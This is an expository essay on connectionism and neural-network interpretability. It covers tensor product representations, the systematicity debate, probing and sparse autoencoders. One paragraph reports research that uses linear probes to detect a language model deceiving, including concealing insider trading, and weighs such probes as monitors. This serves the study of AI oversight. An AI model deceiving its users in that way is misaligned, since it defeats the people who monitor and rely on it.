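In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990), Fodor and McLaughlin argued that this solution fails. Their objection begins with a difference between TPRs and classical symbols. In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini explains that a classical system can't produce a complex representation without also producing its constituents, just as nobody can write a sentence without writing its words. Because the constituents are physically there, a program can respond to them.

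In the table, the grid for "cats as subject" is all 1s, but the grid for "cats chase dogs" contains no 1s. Its units have activations of 2, 0, 0 and 2, which drive what the network does next. We could get the same four numbers by adding up quite different grids. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the constituents of a TPR exist only in the theorist's analysis and have no causal power, so they can't explain how the system behaves.

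If a later layer unbinds the subject, replacing cats with dogs in the subject role changes that layer's input, even if everything in the object role stays the same. The subject is then a cause in the ordinary sense that changing it makes a difference, though it isn't a separate physical object with effects of its own, as Fodor and McLaughlin wanted. Even this weaker sense requires the network to use the roles, and the fact that a vector can be unbound doesn't show that any part of the network unbinds it.

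Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that a TPR permits systematicity without guaranteeing it. Hadley said this argument rests on a principle of nomological necessity, which requires an explanation to show why systematicity follows from the laws governing the system. A modeller can build a network with TPRs, but can just as easily build one that represents "John loves the girl" and not "the girl loves John". Hadley disputed this requirement, and doubted that any other connectionist system of the time would meet it if Smolensky's didn't.

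Neither side persuaded the other. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reports that no major supporter of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had met the challenge. Smolensky replied to Fodor and McLaughlin in a 67-page paper, and *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture* (McLaughlin, 1997) answered only part of it. Both sides were arguing about networks that people had designed to contain TPRs. Smolensky had written in 1990 that the learning methods of the time seemed too weak for a network to learn linguistic representations on its own.

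### Searching for TPRs in trained networks

Networks have since learned to handle language, so researchers can look for TPRs that nobody built into them. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues did this with DISCOVER, a method McCoy and others introduced in 2019. Smolensky is one of the paper's four authors.

DISCOVER starts with a trained network and a hypothesis about which fillers and roles its vectors represent. The researchers then train a second model to produce vectors as close as possible to the network's own, using only the equation

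E = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b,

where f is a filler vector, r is a role vector and ⊗ is the multiplication described above. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the total so that it fits the network's activation space. Training can adjust f, r, W and b, but it can't change the form of the equation. Finally, the researchers feed the equation's vectors to the rest of the original network in place of its own, and count how often the network still produces the entire correct output.

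They first tested small networks that reversed lists of letters, such as Q M Z C. In each network, an encoder turned the list into a vector, and a decoder turned the vector into the reversed list. They tried several ways of assigning roles to the letters. A letter's role could be its position from the left, its position from the right, or both. It could also be the letters immediately before and after it, a scheme that resembles the units for neighbouring sounds in Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense model. As a control, they gave every letter the same role, which records the letters but not their order.

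With the scheme that used both positions, accuracy after replacement was at least 99.98% in all ten separately trained networks. Counting positions only from the right worked nearly as well, and counting only from the left worked poorly, which makes sense for a task that begins with the last letter. McCoy and colleagues then extended the experiment to four network designs and three tasks: copying, reversing and alternating between the two ends of the list. Accuracy with both positions, averaged over ten networks per combination of design and task, was above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3% in the other.

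The equation has many adjustable numbers, but it cannot fit everything. The neighbouring-letter scheme had 729 roles and did worse than the scheme with both positions, which had only 21. The control failed on all three tasks but succeeded when the researchers trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, where the original order is irrelevant. The equation also requires specific relations between vectors, which the design of these networks does not guarantee. With roles counted from the left, for example, the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, has to equal the vector for V M Z.

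### Seven language models

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and each layer produces a vector for every token, so a sentence has no single vector. McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the full stop to represent the sentence, because the full stop is the first token at which information about the whole sentence is available. They studied seven models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b, at five layers each.

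The researchers first checked that the full stop's vector encodes the sentence by training a separate network, a decoder, to reconstruct the text from it. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder made no errors in any model or layer. It typically reproduced, word for word, more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns and more than half of sentences with more varied grammar. When the researchers replaced the original vectors with ones computed from the equation, the decoder still made no errors on the simple sentences and did about as well as before on the lists.

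With the more varied sentences, the replacements did better than the model's own vectors. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, they raised the reader's accuracy from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the model imperfectly realizes a structure that the equation realizes cleanly. The roles behind this result were positions counted from both ends of the sentence. Roles based on grammar did substantially worse, so the full stop's vector seems to encode mostly word order.

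This experiment shows what another network can read from a language model, but not what the model uses. So the researchers also had GPT-OSS-20b do arithmetic, draw conclusions from syllogisms, predict the output of short programs, and change sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. At every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the problem's tokens, except wording shared by all problems in a task, and had the model write its answer from the replacements.

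The best results came from task-specific roles, under which each token carries information about itself and everything before it. A role might specify how the subject noun appears in the vector for an adjective that describes the object. With these roles, the model's average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy on every task. Its normal accuracy was 76% on syllogisms and at least 94% on the other tasks. Schemes in which each token represented only itself did worse, which suggests that the vectors combine information about several words.

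The researchers wrote the procedure that assigned these roles, so the equation's input already included each sentence's grammar. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-OSS can use vectors with this structure, but not how it produces them. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their work to describing a finished feather without explaining how feathers grow.

### Moving an adjective

If the vectors are sums, it should be possible to change one part without changing the others. To turn the list Q M Z into Q M U, the researchers subtracted the equation's pattern for Z in third position from the network's own vector and added the pattern for U in third position. This edit changes every number in the vector by a precise amount. In the small networks, the edited vectors produced the intended output almost every time.

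Researchers made 31 kinds of edit to GPT-OSS's internal representations, which worked 90.3% of the time on average. For example, the model should answer −14 when given −2 + 3 × −4, but changing its internal 3 to an 8 should make it answer −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits kept the filler but changed its role. Moving "polite" from the object to the subject made the model respond as if "The economists stopped the polite tourists" had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". These edits worked 98% of the time for adjectives, 95.8% for relative clauses and 89.2% for prepositional phrases.

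When only the vectors of the word in question were edited, replacing the word still worked almost as well, but changing its role was much less successful. Information about which word it is seems to stay mostly with that token, while information about structure spreads to other tokens. In the passive and present-tense tasks, edits that followed word order but ignored grammar mostly failed. So the model relies on grammatical structure when it transforms a sentence, even though the full stop mainly encodes word order.

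These edits are the best available reply to Fodor and McLaughlin's first objection. Changing the filler of one role changes behaviour in the way a symbolic analysis predicts, which we shouldn't expect if the constituents were only a convenient way for theorists to divide up the numbers. But the constituents are still not separate physical objects, so no experiment of this kind could convince someone who holds that only such objects can be causes.

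### Combinations that DISCOVER had not seen

A successful replacement doesn't rule out the "John-agent" theory. With enough adjustable numbers, training could find an unrelated pattern for each pair of filler and role, so the equation would only appear to combine them. McCoy and colleagues tested this by withholding some pairs when they fitted the equation. For instance, they might leave out every list with C in third position, then use the equation to compute the vector for such a list.

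If the network stored each pair as an unrelated item, the equation could not predict what a missing pair looks like. At best, it could place the familiar letters, leaving the others to be assigned to the remaining positions by guesswork. With n unfamiliar pairs, a guess has a 1 in n! chance of being right, or 1 in 6 for three pairs. The researchers also applied the method to artificial models whose workings they knew. It generalized to new pairs only when the model combined fillers and roles by a consistent rule.

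The equation did better than guessing in nearly all the networks, usually by a wide margin. The exceptions were the Transformer that alternated between the two ends of a list, and GPT-OSS doing arithmetic. Some of the small networks also varied considerably between training runs. Still, the results make it hard to argue that these networks generally use unrelated features for the same word in different positions.

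McCoy and colleagues leave open exactly how networks combine fillers and roles. All the major schemes for encoding symbolic structure in vectors are special cases of the DISCOVER equation, so a good fit doesn't distinguish between them. The equation may also include structure that the network lacks. If a network only recorded positions from the left, an equation with positions from both ends could still match it perfectly, because the positions from the right could go unused. McCoy and colleagues therefore claim that the networks have some structure of this type, but don't claim to have found the simplest description of it.

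### Are conceptual descriptions only rough?

In 1988, Smolensky expected symbolic accounts of intuition to be rough approximations and only subconceptual accounts to be exact. McCoy and colleagues think their results favour his position, which they call limitivism. It holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but don't reach it. They point to edits that fail about one time in ten, and to the reader that did better with idealized vectors than with real ones. They think symbols are too important in these networks to leave out of the explanation, but that the networks don't merely implement a symbolic program.

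An equation that keeps GPT-OSS within a few points of its normal accuracy on six tasks is a good approximation by most standards, so the results support "approximate" better than "rough". Smolensky predicted some of this, since he expected symbolic descriptions to work well when people consciously follow rules, and people do arithmetic and syllogisms largely by rule. The language tasks fit his prediction less well, because he attributed speakers' command of their own language to intuition. But changing a sentence into the passive on request is also a classroom exercise that can be done by rule. McCoy and colleagues note that a simple symbolic program could do all of their tasks perfectly, which isn't true of most things people do with language.

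The tasks also avoid the kind of context dependence in the coffee example. In a TPR, each pair contributes separately to the sum, so the equation has no term for a feature like brown liquid touching porcelain. If GPT-OSS has such features, the equation misses them. That would do little harm here, because putting "The spy helped the poet" into the passive requires no knowledge of spies or poets. The researchers also judged the replacements by the final output, so a word's vector could vary with its neighbours in ways that these tasks don't reveal. A fairer test of the coffee example would need questions that depend on such interactions, for example whether the coffee will spill if someone tips the container.

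McCoy and colleagues don't know what the deviations from the equation are. They may be noise, or they may help networks combine strict structure with the vaguer, statistical side of language. Smolensky's 1988 claim depends on something like the second possibility, because the symbolic description would leave out nothing of interest if the deviations were only noise.

The results also don't show whether the variables are subconceptual. The fillers in these experiments are letters, numbers and words, and most of the roles are positions or familiar grammatical categories. DISCOVER finds a vector for "spy" but doesn't analyse what it consists of. The vector could be a sum of finer features, as Smolensky thought, or an arbitrary code for the word, and the equation would work equally well either way.

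### Does the systematicity challenge still stand?

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) argue that neural networks have not met the challenge. Their paper appeared two months before McCoy and colleagues' and responds mainly to a 2023 *Nature* article by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni. Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many small artificial languages, in which some words stood for coloured discs and others for operations such as repeating a disc three times. The network then had to apply an operation to a word it had only seen alone. Lake and Baroni argued that this training gave the network human-like systematicity.

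Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network had trouble with rules even slightly different from those in its training, and sometimes behaved unsystematically on the kinds of problems it was trained on. The human participants in the original study had needed no such training. This result is evidence against one method and provides little evidence about other networks.

They argue more generally that even systematic behaviour wouldn't be enough. In a language with only four sentences, in which a or b stands in some relation to a or b, a network could memorize all four and behave perfectly. But if every speaker of the language knows all four sentences, and never just three, a memorized list doesn't explain why, whereas an account in which each sentence consists of a relation and two terms does.

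The complaint about behaviour doesn't apply to McCoy and colleagues, because they examined the structure of the vectors. They also found similar structure in networks with different designs and random starting weights, which suggests that it isn't an accident of one training run. However, this regularity comes from training on tasks that rewarded keeping track of order, so the architecture doesn't provide the guarantee that Fodor and McLaughlin demanded. Symbolic systems don't strictly provide it either. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that a symbolic grammar could allow *a* only in first place, though it would need an extra restriction to do so, whereas symbolic grammars are normally systematic without one.

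The test with withheld pairs doesn't settle the matter, because the researchers withheld those pairs only from DISCOVER and not from the networks' training data. When other researchers withhold combinations from a network's training, the network often does badly on them. Kim and Linzen reported in 2020 that networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. Such mistakes in a person would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim about human minds.

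McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop structured vectors only for the combinations it encounters. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early system that learned a separate vector for each word in its vocabulary. Its vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", came close to its vector for "queen". If "queen" had never occurred in the training text, the arithmetic would still have given the right position for the word, but training would not have moved its vector there. It is still unknown whether this also explains the failures of larger networks.

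## What do hidden-unit analysis and probing find?

Smolensky suggested in 1988 that we can find out what the vector for a word or concept consists of by studying what a network's hidden units represent after training. Researchers had already begun to do this and found features that nobody had put into the network's input. Most of these features had familiar names, such as "vowel" or "noun". For each feature, we should ask whether the network learned it or someone supplied it, and whether the name describes what the network learned.

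### Two family trees

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two invented families, one English and one Italian. Each family had twelve members in three generations, and the two trees had the same shape. The network received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "has aunt", and had to turn on the output units for everyone who matched, in this case Colin's aunts. The trees contained 104 facts of this kind, and Hinton used 100 for training.

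Each person had a single input unit, so nothing in the input made Colin more like his sister than like an Italian grandfather. The 24 person units fed into a layer of six hidden units, too few to give each person their own. Hinton inspected the weights into these six units and found that one mainly separated English people from Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the units ignored nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar activation patterns.

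These features make the questions easier. Colin is English and belongs to the youngest generation, and an aunt is a woman one generation up, so the only candidates are his mother and his two aunts. None of the six units encoded the sex of the person in the question, probably because the network could answer without it. Every relationship on Hinton's list fixes the sex of the answer, and a unit in the layer for relationships encoded the answer's sex. Hinton expected that adding a relationship like "spouse" would have put more pressure on the network to encode the person's own sex.

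He trained the network twice from different random weights and tested it on the four remaining facts. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Four questions make a small test, but a network that relied on simple associations between people would have failed it. In training, the person in each test question had occurred only with other answers, so those associations would have favored wrong answers.

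The network learned these features, since "generation" appears nowhere in its input. But Hinton had built the trees so that generation and family branch largely determine the answers, and he named the features himself. To avoid asking whether a network really understands "old", he proposed listing the people for whom a unit is active. Each unit then divides the people into two sets, and learning is a search for useful divisions. The units may also be tidy partly because of his training method. After every update he shrank all the weights by 0.2%, which made them easier to interpret because only the useful ones stayed large.

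Nationality and generation are finer than the concept "Colin", but they are still everyday concepts, and someone working out who Colin's aunts are might well think about generations. Hinton's network therefore broke concepts of individual people down into other concepts, without going below the level of concepts people could use for the task.

### Vowels and spelling

NETtalk, a network that turns text into speech, takes seven letters of English text at a time and produces the sound of the middle one. The standard version in Sejnowski and Rosenberg's *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987) had 80 hidden units, about 20% of which were highly active for any one input. A few units were easy to describe, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities.

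Sejnowski and Rosenberg studied the layer as a whole by calculating its average activation vector for each of 79 letter-sound pairings. They then used hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the two closest vectors or groups until they form a single tree. The tree's main division completely separated vowels from consonants. Among the vowels, pairings with the same letter tended to be close together, while consonant pairings clustered more by how similar they sounded.

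Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated this for three networks with different initial weights. The trained weights were completely different, and the researchers could not match units in one network with units that did the same job in another. But the trees differed only in some details. They concluded that we should look for a network's stable properties in groups of units, which supports the idea that the right variables are more abstract than single units.

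Whether the network had discovered anything about sounds is less clear, because the experimenters had coded each sound in the output layer by 21 features, such as voicing, tongue position and vowel height. Training therefore encouraged similar hidden-unit patterns for similar sounds. In *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, Rosenberg (1987) removed this help by training a new version with a separate output unit for each sound, so that no two sounds were more alike in the output code than any others. The new version still got 90% of the sounds right in words it hadn't seen.

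Vowels and consonants separated again. The vowels also divided by whether they are made at the front or back of the mouth, and then by height, although the network had received no information about mouths. Rosenberg summarized the similarities between ten vowels with three numbers per vowel and used these to predict the textbook values for position and height, with a correlation of 0.96 for both. Even three predictors unrelated to these values would account for a third of the variation among ten vowels on average, but these accounted for 92%.

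Rosenberg then used the dictionary to count how often each letter spells each vowel. The vowels in "beat" and "bit", both made at the front of the mouth, often share the letters e and i, while those in "boot" and "book" share o and u. From the spellings alone, he could predict a vowel's front-to-back position with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation for height was lower, at 0.79, and might be due to chance with so few vowels. As far as he knew, nobody had described this regularity in English before.

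So the hidden units had a feature that matches "front vowel", but "usually spelled with e or i" describes it almost as well and is closer to the information the network had. If Rosenberg had stopped at the clustering, he could easily have concluded that the network had learned how the mouth produces vowels. The spelling description is better but less familiar, which gives some support to Smolensky's suspicion that networks use features unlike those in existing theories.

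### Words in sentences

Jeffrey Elman's *Finding Structure in Time* (1990) applied the same analysis to words. Elman used a recurrent network, which feeds a copy of its hidden activations from each step back in at the next, so its state depends on earlier inputs. He gave the network a long series of two- and three-word sentences, one word at a time, and trained it to predict the next word. Each word had its own input unit, so the input contained no information about which words were similar.

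Elman averaged the hidden vectors for each word over all its occurrences and clustered the averages. Nouns separated from verbs, and the nouns divided into animate and inanimate things. Within those groups, people separated from animals, and foods from breakable objects. The network learned these groupings from word order alone. However, Elman had generated the sentences with a program that chose words from lists such as humans, foods and verbs of eating, so the clusters recovered categories he had used to create the data. The result is good evidence that prediction alone can teach a network word classes, but these classes are no finer than the ones taught in school.

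Averaging a word's vectors also removes the differences between its occurrences, which have no everyday name. Elman found that the vectors for individual occurrences of a word were close together but not identical, and that they varied with the word's place in the sentence and the words before it. Smolensky expected the same kind of variation in the pattern for coffee, depending on the cup or can around it.

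*Learning the hidden structure of speech* describes networks trained on recorded speech instead of letters or words. Some of their units matched the traditional distinction between vowels and consonants, but others responded to "novel and nonstandard features". These are the best candidates from this period for learned features without names. They are also the hardest to report, because a researcher who can't name a feature has to describe it by listing the sounds that activate it.

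### Can different networks share content?

The three NETtalk networks had the same tree but different units, which raises a problem for Paul Churchland's proposal that a representation gets its meaning from its position in a network's activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that positions can only be compared within the same space. To compare two networks with different units, and perhaps different numbers of them, we would first have to know which dimensions in one mean the same as which dimensions in the other, but sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain.

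Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, argued that two networks can represent things similarly even if their dimensions don't match, as long as the distances between their representations do. Suppose one network has two hidden units and represents red as (0, 0), yellow as (3, 0) and blue as (0, 4). The distances between the three colours are 3, 4 and 5. Another network has three hidden units and represents red as (1, 1, 1), yellow as (1, 7, 1) and blue as (1, 1, 9), so the corresponding distances are 6, 8 and 10. The networks have different numbers of units and different activation values, but the distances are perfectly correlated.

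In general, m inputs give m(m − 1)/2 distances per network, and the similarity between two networks is measured by the correlation between their lists of distances. Shifting, rotating or reflecting all the points in a network doesn't change the distances, and multiplying all its distances by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation. To use the method, researchers only need to know which input produced each point.

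Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Networks with three to ten hidden units developed very similar distances between their hidden-layer activations, with an average correlation of 0.93 between networks. These distances had a correlation of only 0.23 with the distances between the inputs, so the hidden layers weren't simply copying the input.

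Laakso and Cottrell also gave different networks different codes for the same colours, comparing the networks to species with different senses. Networks trained on three of the codes had correlations above 0.8, but two of those codes were almost equivalent to begin with. The fourth code numbered the samples from 1 to 627 and had almost no correlation with the others. In a second experiment, networks trained on a version of this code had a correlation of about 0.3 with the others, and they attributed this low figure mostly to shorter training. The evidence for agreement across truly different senses is therefore weaker than the evidence for networks of different sizes, which agreed closely.

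All these networks had learned the same five labels. Training on those labels pulls reds together and pushes them away from blues, which is enough to make distances agree to some extent. The agreement may therefore reflect the concepts the experimenters supplied more than anything finer. Like multidimensional scaling, the method also can't identify features. It answers Fodor and Lepore by removing the need to choose directions, but Smolensky's theory requires directions.

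Neuroscientists have the same problem when they compare a model with a brain. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, point out that matching units in a model to channels of a brain recording is complicated. Their method also compares patterns of similarity. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such comparisons can mislead researchers about mechanism when the systems are complex and the stimuli vary in many ways. In a simple case like NETtalk, a network that grouped vowels by spelling could produce much the same distances as a person who grouped them by tongue position.

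### Asking for one feature at a time

Clustering displays whatever structure is most prominent and leaves the researcher to name it. A probe works the other way round, because the researcher chooses the label in advance, for example "noun". The simplest version is a linear probe,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b))),

where h is the activation vector, w is a direction, b is a constant and p is the probability that the label applies. The term w · h multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If h = (3, 1), w = (1, −1) and b = −1, then w · h + b is 2 − 1 = 1, and p is about 0.73. Training changes w and b but leaves the network alone.

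If the probe is accurate on new examples, the network's vectors contain information about the label that one weighted sum can extract. Later units in the network also take weighted sums, so they could extract it too. Bereska and Gavves call probing a top-down approach because researchers choose high-level concepts beforehand and then look for them in the network. A probe can look for a subconceptual feature if someone can label examples of it, as phoneticians can with roundedness. But researchers mostly have labels for concepts they already use, so probe results are a poor guide to what other features the network represents.

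Even for the chosen label, a probe can be accurate without the network using the information, as in the example of units A and B. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment we might work out the word they spelled from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang examined whether the equipment is doing the work. They made up a control task by giving every word a random label and keeping it the same wherever the word occurred, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 2. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them itself. Hewitt and Liang defined

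selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A hypothetical probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels has a selectivity, the difference between the two scores, of only 7 points. Its high score is weak evidence about the network, because the probe can learn almost anything about individual words. A second probe that scores 96% and 70% has a selectivity of 26 points, so its result is more informative despite the lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found this pattern when they compared probes with hidden layers to linear ones. The two kinds were about equally good at parts of speech, but the linear probes were much worse at memorizing random labels.

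A selective probe still establishes only that the information is available. To find out whether it matters, we can remove it and run the rest of the network. To remove what a linear probe reads, we subtract the part of the vector that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w.

With w = (1, −1), this changes (3, 1) to (2, 2), as in the example of units A and B. After the change, w · h′ = 0 for every vector, so the probe can no longer tell the examples apart. Another probe might find the same information along a different direction, so researchers usually train a new probe and repeat the step until no linear probe does better than guessing.

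In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They removed the directions in its representations that encoded a property, such as part of speech, and measured how much worse its predictions became. Removing many directions damages a network whatever they encode, so the researchers compared the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy in reading a property was a poor guide to how much BERT depended on that property.

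Removal erases only the information about a property that a linear probe can read, and it also erases information about anything that regularly occurs with that property. If nouns in the training text are usually longer than verbs, erasing the difference between nouns and verbs will also erase much of the information about length, and any resulting damage to performance could come from either loss.

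Such correlations are also a problem for ordinary probes. If most pictures of boats include water, a probe can identify the boats by detecting water. *Probing the Probes* (2025) tested this on image classifiers by deliberately building probes that relied on misleading correlations, and they were almost as accurate as normal ones. High accuracy therefore doesn't even establish that a probe's direction represents the concept in its label.

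A probe can be useful for monitoring even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on simple examples of honesty and dishonesty in the language model Llama-3.3-70B, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as the model concealing insider trading. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary conversations triggered a false alarm, the probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers thought this promising for monitoring but not yet reliable enough to defend against deception. A monitor can detect deception from anything that reliably accompanies it, but an explanation of why the model deceives has to identify what the model uses.

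### Black and white, mine and theirs

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs, turning over any of the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games. The model was not given the board or the rules, but it learned to predict moves that were almost always legal. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether it kept track of the board.

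They trained a probe for each square to predict whether it was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than a fifth of the squares wrong. Probes with a hidden layer got fewer than 2% wrong, but about a quarter wrong when trained on a network with random weights, so the probe alone didn't explain the low error. When the researchers changed the model's activations so that the probe decoded a different board, the predicted moves generally changed to ones that were legal on the new board. The natural conclusion was that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not as directions in activation space.

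Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg overturned the second half of this conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They changed the disc labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "theirs", where "mine" refers to the player about to move. Linear probes then worked almost perfectly, and pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed the predicted moves as expected.

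We can see why the labels matter by writing s = 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and s = −1 if it doesn't, and t = 1 if black is about to move and t = −1 if white is:

| About to move | Disc belongs to | s | t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | that player | 1 | 1 | black |
| black | opponent | −1 | 1 | white |
| white | that player | 1 | −1 | white |
| white | opponent | −1 | −1 | black |

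A disc is black exactly when s × t = 1. Suppose the network encodes s and t along separate directions, and a linear probe classifies a disc as black when as + bt + c is positive. The two black rows require a + b + c and −a − b + c to be positive, so their sum, 2c, must be positive. The two white rows require −a + b + c and a − b + c to be negative, so 2c must also be negative. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions. A probe with a hidden layer succeeds because it can compute s × t.

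The relative labels suit the model's task because the model has to predict moves for both players, and the same rule for legal moves applies to both when discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs". With fixed colours, it would need a separate rule for each player. If Li and colleagues had probed only positions with black to move, they might have found a linear code for colour, since "black" and "mine" refer to the same discs in those positions. The same probe would have given reversed answers on white's turns.

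Neither vocabulary is subconceptual, because anyone who plays Othello thinks about whose disc is on a square. But the example shows that negative results can mislead at any level. The model's variables were simple, and the linear probes failed because the researchers had trained them to detect a combination of those variables. A feature that people have no word for would be much harder to find by probing, since nobody would know which labels to try. Sparse autoencoders, which learn their dictionary without labels, are meant to avoid this problem.

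## Are the features found by sparse autoencoders subconceptual?

Some features found by sparse autoencoders are subconceptual, but many match familiar concepts, such as "Arabic script" or "DNA sequence". Others are finer than everyday concepts, but usually because they cover only some of a concept's cases. Smolensky used "finer" to mean smaller pieces of meaning that many concepts share. This difference comes from the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders and from how researchers train them.

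### Features as directions

Elhage and colleagues break the linear representation hypothesis, the idea behind feature directions, into two claims. Decomposability means we can understand an activation vector one feature at a time, because the meaning of each feature doesn't depend on the values of the others. Linearity means each feature has its own direction. The features may be very complicated functions of the input, since only the step from the features to the activation vector has to be linear.

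Some researchers expect networks to encode features as directions because most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums. A unit can read a feature in one step if it lies along a direction, whereas other codes would take several layers to read. This doesn't prove that networks use linear codes, and whether a code is linear depends on which features we look for. For example, Othello-GPT's code for the board was linear for "mine" and "theirs" but not for "black" and "white".

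Smolensky's theory fits this hypothesis for fine features but not for whole concepts. In his coffee example, "hot liquid" could have the same pattern in every context, but the pattern for coffee changed with its container. If networks had one fixed direction for coffee, that would be evidence against his view.

### More features than dimensions

A space with n dimensions can hold at most n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Superposition relies on these slightly overlapping directions. Smolensky used the word "superposition" more broadly in 1990. Klindt and colleagues define his version as representing a combination by the sum of the vectors for its parts, however many features there are.

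We can see how superposition works with three features in a plane. Let their directions be W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−½, √3/2) and W₃ = (−½, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. The activation vector is the sum of the directions of the active features, and a later layer reads it along each direction and applies a ReLU:

| Active features | Activation vector | Readings along W₁, W₂, W₃ | After the ReLU |
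|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the false readings and the result is exact. When two are active, the later layer reads each at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. The code is therefore useful only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is independently active half the time, at least one other feature is active 75% of the time that feature 1 is active. If each is active 5% of the time, this falls to about 10%.

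Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such codes. They invented five features of differing importance and trained small networks to compress them into two dimensions and recover them. When every feature was always present, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five in a pentagon.

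Networks without a ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. In those networks every false reading adds to the error, but a ReLU turns negative ones into zero, so they add no error while only one feature is active. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far these results apply to real networks.

Superposition would explain why single units often respond to unrelated things, because a network with more feature directions than units can't give each feature its own unit. But units can become mixtures for other reasons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical network with one on-off unit and four equally likely situations, each followed by a different token. If the unit turns on only for the first situation, the network predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time.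 Its average loss, the measure of error used in training, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit turns on for the first two situations, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed unit, even though this network has no overlapping directions.

### Mixtures instead of microfeatures

Smolensky and today's researchers both say that networks have distributed representations, but they can mean different things by it. Chris Olah's *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (2023) illustrates the difference with coloured shapes. A network could have one unit for green, another for square, and so on, and represent a green square by turning on both. Olah calls this composition. Alternatively, a network could use the 16 on-off patterns of four units, assigning one arbitrary pattern to each of 16 coloured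 shapes. This is superposition at its most extreme, and no single unit stands for a colour or a shape.

In both composition and superposition, each unit takes part in many patterns. Composition supports the kind of generalization that Hinton and colleagues illustrated with apes and onions, because similar things share units, while superposition makes room for more items. Olah argues that the two compete, since a pattern that already means "green and square together" can't also stand for something else. Networks can still combine the two when only a few features are active at once. For example, units A and B together could mean green, while D and E together mean square.

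The past-tense model used composition, since many words shared each of its phonetic units. Units in current language models often work differently. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one unit responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This mixture is hardly a concept anyone consciously uses, so the unit fits the negative half of Smolensky's hypothesis (8b), that individual units don't have the meanings of conscious concepts. But a unit that mixes unrelated subjects isn't finer-grained than any of them. If such a network has subconceptual features, we have to look for them in directions across its units.

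### How to train a sparse autoencoder

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to separate an activation vector h into such directions. It has an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector:

f = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder first subtracts b_d, a fixed vector that acts as a baseline. The weights W_e then give one total for each latent, b_e shifts the totals, and the ReLU sets negative ones to zero. A negative shift is useful because it also removes small positive readings caused by overlap. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by its direction, which is a column of W_d, then adds the results and restores the baseline. Training adjusts these weights and shifts to make the loss

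L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

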